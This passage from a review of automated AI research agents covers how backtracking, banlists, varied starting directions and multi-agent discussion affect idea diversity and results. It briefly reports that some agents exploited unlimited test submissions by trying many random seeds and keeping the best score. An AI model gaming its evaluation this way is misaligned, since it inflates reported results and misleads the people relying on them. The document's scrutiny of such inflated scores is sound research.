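When the momentum falls below a threshold, PACEvolve clears the context and returns to an earlier version of the program, usually one from early in the run. This goes further than flushing, because the agent also loses the program it had been improving. If several searches run in parallel, it may instead bring in material from another search, especially one that has made more progress.

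Yan and colleagues added the parts of PACEvolve one at a time to a plain loop and ran each version ten times on an equation-recovery task. Pruning weak ideas from the history improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs stayed stuck. Pruning never removes the leading idea, even if it is a dead end. Backtracking improved the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, since it explores during trials that a successful run would have used for refinement. Adding exchanges between parallel searches then raised the average again.

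This order of testing measures the effect of adding backtracking to a pruned history, but not the effect of backtracking alone. PACEvolve also checks new ideas against its permanent record of failures, so it combines fresh starts with something close to a banlist.

### Nine agents with different directions

Agents can also start from different ideas, rather than diverging only as the search proceeds. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of this in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23.

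Each agent's prompt suggested a different and deliberately vague direction. One suggested tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another suggested changing the weight of different training examples. The agents could otherwise work as they liked, and they shared their findings and code. They reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a second team of nine, which worked without separate directions, improved more slowly and finished lower than the first. Anthropic puts the second team's final score at almost triple the human result, which means a little under 0.69.

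To compare the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of 11 families of methods, such as self-training or data filtering. At each step, they calculated the entropy of the agents' distribution across these families. With nine agents, the maximum is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

The team without directions quickly converged on self-training and a few other families, while the team with directions remained spread out. Some of that spread came from the prompts, which started the agents in different families. The fact that they stayed apart is more informative, because they could read each other's results and were free to switch.

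There was only one team of each kind, so the difference in the final score could be partly luck. The score of 0.97 may also be too high, because the agents could submit unlimited answers to the test that graded them. Some took advantage of this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another leading method brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

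The directions may have worked because they were vague. In smaller development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents then did much worse. Most of the ideas again clustered around a few approaches, especially self-training. Many others sounded sensible but failed in practice, after the agents had committed to them.

### Starting from human proposals

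A larger study from August 2026 tested specific ideas written by people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models. They collected 30 proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each.

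In 30 runs, the whole team started from one human proposal. The agents had to implement it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner next tested whether giving agents different proposals would help them make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. They compared teams with no human proposal, teams with one shared proposal, and teams in which each agent had a different one, running each arrangement seven times.

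The teams with five different proposals began with a wider range of methods. Their entropy was 1.9 bits (equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families) for the teams with a shared proposal. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The teams without any human proposal had the highest average score at the end, although the difference could be due to chance.

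These agents also started a fresh session for every new method, but this did not keep the search broad. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. In its summary, Anthropic describes the agents as mostly converging on methods favoured in the literature and then refining them. Each agent kept a file of the methods it had tried and their scores. All five also read the same survey of published research and the same leaderboard, which ranked every method and let agents build on each other's code. Any of these could have led the agents to similar methods.

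The two studies had conflicting results on whether different starting points have a lasting effect. The August experiment is stronger evidence about final scores because it repeated each arrangement seven times, but it covered only one task and used detailed proposals instead of vague directions. It also measured entropy over the last 11 methods, while the other study measured it across agents at one moment, so the figures in bits are not directly comparable.

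Pressure for novelty throughout the run had a more lasting effect on the ideas. In two further tests, the system accepted a method only if a judge model rated it as surprising enough. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 out of 100, and the method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%. For power seeking, the novelty rating rose from 42 to 66, but the share of the gap closed stayed at 41%. In a separate audit, the more novel winner did much better than the less novel one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Because the judge filters methods, it works more like a ban on familiar ideas than a new starting point.

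### Agents that discuss their ideas

The agents in both Anthropic studies shared results but submitted their own methods. In other systems, several agents discuss a problem and produce one joint answer, which can narrow the range of ideas further.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Groups of agents discussed each topic before an editor wrote a single proposal. The study measured variety with the Vendi Score, an effective number of distinct ideas. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals received slightly higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but the marks came from the same model that wrote most of the proposals, and nobody carried out the research.

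This seems to contradict the experiments by Ning and colleagues, in which specialist roles greatly widened the search. The results may differ because the training-recipe agents each submitted their own edits, while the experts had to agree on one proposal. Roles probably add more variety when the search keeps the specialists' proposals separate.

Adding more agents to a discussion had little effect on the variety of their proposals. The Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, rose only from about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven. Having the agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's helped more and gave the most varied proposals at the start. Splitting the agents into subgroups also restored some variety midway through the discussion.

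In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it had started. The researchers tried 13 kinds of remedy, including mixing models from different companies, removing the agents' memory, asking for more diversity and adding random material every 30 rounds. None reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. A single model that read only its own output levelled off in a similar way, so the effect did not require discussion with other agents.

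An automated search is less closed than this experiment, because every trial returns a result that the model did not write. The experiment also had only three runs per condition and used a strict statistical correction, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it gives reason to doubt that mixing models or asking for variety will be enough without new outside information.

### What each remedy removes and costs

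| Remedy | What it takes away from the agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the conversation | earlier reasoning and the record of failures | the agent may repeat failed edits |
| Forking | nothing | the search discards most branches |
| Backtracking | recent history and the latest program | the search gives up some progress |
| Different starting directions | nothing | some agents may start from a poor idea |
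| Separate roles | responsibility for other subjects | a good idea may fall outside every role |
| Writing before reading others' ideas | other agents' ideas, for a time | agents may duplicate each other's work |

Different starting directions are the easiest to try when a search already uses several agents, since they need only a few extra words in each prompt. Forking takes a lot of computing time, but it doesn't require anyone to know which directions are promising.

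Keeping agents apart can also make their results worse. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the shared forum and leaderboard from their sycophancy search, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. The comparison used only one run of each version, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these two results did. In the Parameter Golf experiments, agents without the shared record also did worse. Letting agents work alone at first and share their results later might preserve more of the benefits of both separation and sharing.

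A fresh context could also include a banlist. The new agent would receive the files and a short list of failed edits, but not the long conversation that produced them. The memory files in the August study were similar to such a list, but they recorded everything an agent had tried, and the study did not include a comparison without them.

A simple way to test the combination in Fork-and-Flush is to give the list to two of the four new agents in each round, as Cai and colleagues did with the instruction to try something different. Over 178 rounds, chance alone would be unlikely to move either group's share of wins about seven percentage points from 50%. The rounds would also show how many failed edits agents without the list repeat.

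## Whether a wider range of ideas gives better results

Arguments for anti-anchoring measures usually assume that the measures widen the range of ideas and that a wider range leads to better solutions. Either assumption can be false. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder, but the ideas became much more alike, with a diversity score of 0.575. The score was 0.739 when people chose the problem and an agent proposed the solution.

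Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, report two small tests that measured both what the agents tried and how the score changed. Their system, built at Amazon, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to write GPU kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. In one test, they relaunched four stalled searches with and without an instruction to try a structural change. The scores differed by at most 0.3%, but almost no structural changes occurred in either group, so the test can't show whether such changes help. In the other, a special mode raised the share of attempts that switched to a different family of designs from 3.6% to 77.8%, but the effect on the score was inconclusive, with only four searches in each group.

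### Narrowing a search on purpose

The most direct evidence for breadth comes from an experiment in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) that reduced it. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 attempted 22 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent began with up to five draft solutions and then improved them. The normal prompt asked for variety, showed the agent its earlier drafts, and requested one simple draft, two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. The altered prompt dropped the requests for variety and different levels of complexity, and told the agent to make its drafts similar.

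The altered prompt made the drafts less varied. The share of tasks on which agents used no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate, the share of attempts good enough for a Kaggle medal, fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another. With ten runs per task, that is about 15 and 18 fewer medals in 220 attempts.

Roughly half of this loss came from two text-normalisation competitions. The narrow agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on.

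Breadth therefore helped partly because an agent that could not implement one idea might still implement another. Suppose an agent can get any one approach to work with probability 0.7, and retrying a failed approach never helps. Five drafts of one approach then produce a working solution 70% of the time, while drafts of two unrelated approaches do so 91% of the time. If the probability is 0.95, the second approach adds less than five points. Today's agents are much better programmers than DeepSeek-R1, so this part of the benefit has probably shrunk. But Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect breadth to matter more as coding improves, because choosing what to try will become the main difficulty.

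The altered prompt may also have lowered the medal rate by removing the request for a simple first draft, which was the draft most likely to run. The experiment compared ordinary variety with deliberate sameness, so it does not show that an agent with ordinary variety would benefit from more variety.

The same study found a correlation between diversity and medals across 11,000 runs with six other language models. The three stronger language models used an average of 3.5 types of model in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones used 2.8. A more capable language model may both know more methods and implement them better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites the study for the claim that diversity predicts performance. The correlation supports that claim but does not show that diversity causes better performance.

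### Two versions of FML-bench

FML-bench is a set of research tasks in which agents try to improve existing machine-learning code. The first version, from 2025, had eight tasks. It measured diversity by converting each version of the code into an embedding e and averaging the distance from the centre ē of all n valid versions:

D = (1/n) Σ ‖eₜ − ē‖

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) concluded from *FML-bench* that agents with broad strategies had higher diversity and performed better. In the 2025 results, diversity and performance were positively correlated on six of the eight tasks and negatively correlated on the other two. The positive correlations included 0.96 for continual learning, 0.86 for fairness, 0.72 for generalisation and 0.48 for data efficiency.

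The study tested only five combinations of agent and model. If each combination supplied one point per task, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance. Only one of the four correlations, the one for continual learning, does.

When the model is held fixed, the results are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. The AI Scientist, which develops several ideas in parallel, had higher average diversity than AIDE, which searches a tree of solutions. The AI Scientist did better on five of the eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only three with GPT-5.

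Diversity also did not predict which model would give better results with the same agent. The AI Scientist's diversity was 25.0 with GPT-5 and 20.7 with Gemini, but Gemini gave the better result on five tasks.

The runs differed greatly in length. The AI Scientist completed all of its 100 steps, AIDE completed between 38% and 79% on average, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, stopped after about 7%. An agent that stops that early has little chance to try a wide range of ideas or to find a good solution. The scoring may also have favoured breadth, because it took the best test-set result from three rounds, and the best result tends to be higher when results vary more, even if the average is no better.

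A new version in May 2026 removed most of these problems. Zou and colleagues ran six agents on 18 tasks, three times each, all with GPT-5.4, the same code editor and a budget of 100 steps. The benchmark chose each run's final program using validation data and scored it once on a separate test set. The table shows improvement as a share of each task's full score range, and an approximate number of clusters calculated from the average number per valid step.

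| Agent | Search method | Clusters of similar programs per run | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | tree search in stages | 3.5 | 0.193 |
| *Autoresearch* | keeps only improvements to one program | 2.8 | 0.192 |
| AIDE | tree search from the best program | 3.2 | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | evolving population | 6.6 | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | parallel chains of ideas | 4.9 | 0.132 |
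| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 3.2 | 0.132 |

*Autoresearch*, with the fewest clusters, did almost as well as the leader, and OpenEvolve, with the most, came fourth. Across all 324 runs, the rank correlation between improvement and clusters per valid step was 0.01. The correlation between improvement and average distance from the centre, the measure used in the first version, was 0.09 and not significant.

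Zou and colleagues found that better runs tended to move further from the starting code (a correlation of 0.12) and concentrate their changes in fewer directions (0.14). Both correlations are weak, and neither would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures tested. OpenEvolve did the opposite of these better runs, visiting many clusters close to its starting code.

Pooling all the runs could also hide a real effect. Average improvement was about 0.01 on some tasks and 0.89 on another, and distances between embeddings probably depend on the size and type of the code. Correlations within each task would be more informative. The May results undermine the earlier claim that diversity predicts success, but they are not strong evidence that breadth is harmful.

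### New solutions close to good ones

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the search method fixed and varied the model. Fifteen models worked on eight tasks, which included finding short delivery routes, prompts, equations and rules for packing bins. Each model made two runs per task, with 30 generations of ten proposals in each run, for a total of 72,000 proposals. The study measured a proposal's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier solution.

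Average novelty had almost no relationship with the final score. The best predictor of the final score was how often a model improved on the best solution so far. This explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. The relationship is partly true by definition, because every such improvement raises the final score.

In a less circular comparison, based on single steps, models whose proposals differed more from the solutions they built on tended to finish with worse scores. This relationship disappeared once the analysis included how often proposals improved on those solutions, so large changes seem to have been a disadvantage mainly because they succeeded less often.

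Novelty did help when the proposals within a generation were similar to each other, making a new best solution more likely, but it brought little benefit when they were scattered. In a task to find a route through 60 cities, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started with routes of similar quality. Gemini's routes gradually became more alike and kept improving, while Mistral continued to produce unfamiliar routes that were no better.

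To test whether refinement caused the improvement, Zhang and colleagues replaced some proposals from a model that refines well with proposals from one that refines poorly. On the route and bin-packing tasks, results got steadily worse as they replaced a larger share. But switching models changes more than refinement, so the test does not isolate the cause.

These results do not transfer directly to a banlist. A weak model may produce novel solutions because it fails to follow what worked, which need not be true of a strong model that avoids its own failed edits. The models are also old, and the loop already removed duplicate proposals, so the study had less wasteful repetition. The study still suggests that a banlist should remove failed edits without driving the proposer away from the current best solution.

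### More attempts or better choices

The largest measured gain in the kernel-writing system came from making more attempts. Qu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which kernel to work on next. In one, a language model read the record of earlier kernels, chose a starting point and wrote a direction for each agent. In the other, a fixed formula favoured kernels that were fast or that few agents had tried to improve.

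After 24 hours, the model-led search had the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems. It had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, largely because it kept all its agents busy while the formula-led search left some idle. When Qu and colleagues compared the searches after equal numbers of attempts, the model-led search was ahead on 15 problems and behind on 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's choices were therefore no better per attempt than the formula's.

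Requiring agents to consult reference material did not help either. In a test on 233 problems, agents that had to consult it produced kernels about 2% slower than agents that could choose whether to read it. This difference, too, could be due to chance, and technical faults slightly disadvantaged the agents that had to consult the material.

Preventing repeats can improve a search without improving its ideas, because each prevented repeat frees a trial. The benefit would be small in this system, which already detects code identical to an earlier kernel and returns the old result without another timed run. A banlist that slows the loop could make results worse if the wider range of ideas does not make up for the lost trials.

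### When it is better to concentrate

Staying close to a good idea makes sense while small changes still bring regular gains. Suppose a small change succeeds with probability s and gains g. A new direction takes k trials to develop and has probability q of bringing a gain of G. Over k trials, small changes are worth more on average if

k × s × g > q × G.

Suppose a new direction takes k = 20 trials to develop and has a probability q = 0.1 of producing a gain G = 10g, where g is the gain from one successful small change. The new direction is then worth g on average. Early in a search, small changes may succeed 20% of the time, so 20 of them are worth 4g on average. On a plateau where only 2% succeed, they are worth 0.4g, and the new direction is the better choice. The two options are equal when 5% of small changes succeed. If fewer than 20 trials remain, the search can't finish developing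 the new direction.

The calculation leaves out the further improvements that a new direction may make possible. These are worth more in a longer search, because there is more time to find them.

Concentrating on one subject also helps when one discovery provides most of the gain. On NanoChat-D12, for example, Ning and colleagues' agents got most of their gain by following up the switch to faster attention code. Telling them to leave that subject after the first success could have prevented the later improvements.

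In the kernel searches, the first 2% of attempts produced 81% of the total speedup, and the first 15% produced 93%. A short search may therefore lose little by trying only obvious edits, as long as it does not repeat those that failed.

### When breadth is worth the cost

The May version of FML-bench offers some evidence that a broader search works better on plateaus. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks by how often small changes brought gains. Of seven agents, *autoresearch* ranked first where such gains were common but sixth where they were rare. On one generalisation task, it improved the score by 0.067, compared with 0.245 for AI Scientist v2, although results on that task varied widely between runs.

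The seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, begins like *autoresearch*. If its score has not improved for a set number of steps, it starts several branches from the best programs so far. Its mean improvement was 0.208, slightly above the 0.193 and 0.192 of the two leading agents, and it ranked first or second on both groups of tasks. But Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into these groups after seeing the results, and they tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks they had used in designing it.

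Longer searches have more time to improve ideas that start poorly. Of the 235 best kernels in *CompoundingKernel*, 75 descended from a kernel that was more than 10% slower than the best available at the time. In one case, an agent replaced part of a kernel that ran 9.71 times as fast as the baseline, and the resulting kernel ran only 1.52 times as fast as the baseline. The next agent repaired it, raising its speed to 7.10 times the baseline, and a third combined it with the best kernel of the time to reach 13.97. Descendants of the combined kernel eventually reached 27.36.

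The best kernel that did not descend from the slow kernel reached 24.87, so building on the slow kernel may have added about 10%. The benefit is uncertain because 93% of the kernels in that search descended from the slow kernel, leaving few attempts at other designs. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded the slow kernel, and a banlist might then have blocked the new design.

A wider range of ideas may also matter more when agents can overfit the score. Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling improved results on outside tests but not the in-loop gain, so anyone looking only at the in-loop metric would have missed the benefit of the wider search.

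FML-bench does not show the same pattern. OpenEvolve visited the most clusters and also had the largest average gap between its validation and test improvements, 0.045, while AI Scientist v2 had the smallest, 0.025. This is weak evidence against a protective effect because there were only six agents, which differed in many ways. The tests also differed, since FML-bench used new data for the same task, while He and colleagues tested related abilities as well.

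Fork-and-Flush, which gives agents fresh contexts, raised scores in long searches, but starting from different human proposals did not clearly raise them in Anthropic's August study.

### A decisive test of a banlist

No published experiment has isolated the effect of a banlist on both the range of ideas and the final result. A decisive experiment would run two groups of searches with the same model, starting program, roles, trial budget and history in the prompt, and give only one group banlists. The loop would have to build each search's banlist from that search's own failures, because a list from earlier runs would give one group information that the other lacked.

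The group without a banlist should see the names of the same failed edits in the same place, but not be told that they failed. Otherwise, a longer prompt or a reminder of the names could explain any difference between the groups. The researchers would measure the re-proposal rate, the effective number of ideas and the score on a test that the search never uses. If the re-proposal rate and the number of ideas did not change, the experiment would not show whether breadth helps, as with the failed attempt to make stalled kernel searches try structural changes.

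A banlist could still improve the score by saving trials rather than by widening the range of ideas. To separate these effects, a third group could work without a banlist but receive an extra trial for every exact repeat. If it did as well as the banlist group, the saved trials would be enough to explain the gain. The experiment should also compare the groups after equal computing time, since comparing the kernel searches by time gave a different result than comparing them by number of attempts.

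The tasks should include a rough program with many easy improvements and a well-tuned one with few, because the banlist may help only on the second. For each task, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 searches per group, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

A search of 200 five-minute trials with the *autoresearch* script takes about 17 GPU-hours. Two groups of 63 searches would need about 2,100 GPU-hours for one task, and the third group would add at least half that. By comparison, Audran-Reiss and colleagues' 11,000 runs took 264,000 GPU-hours.
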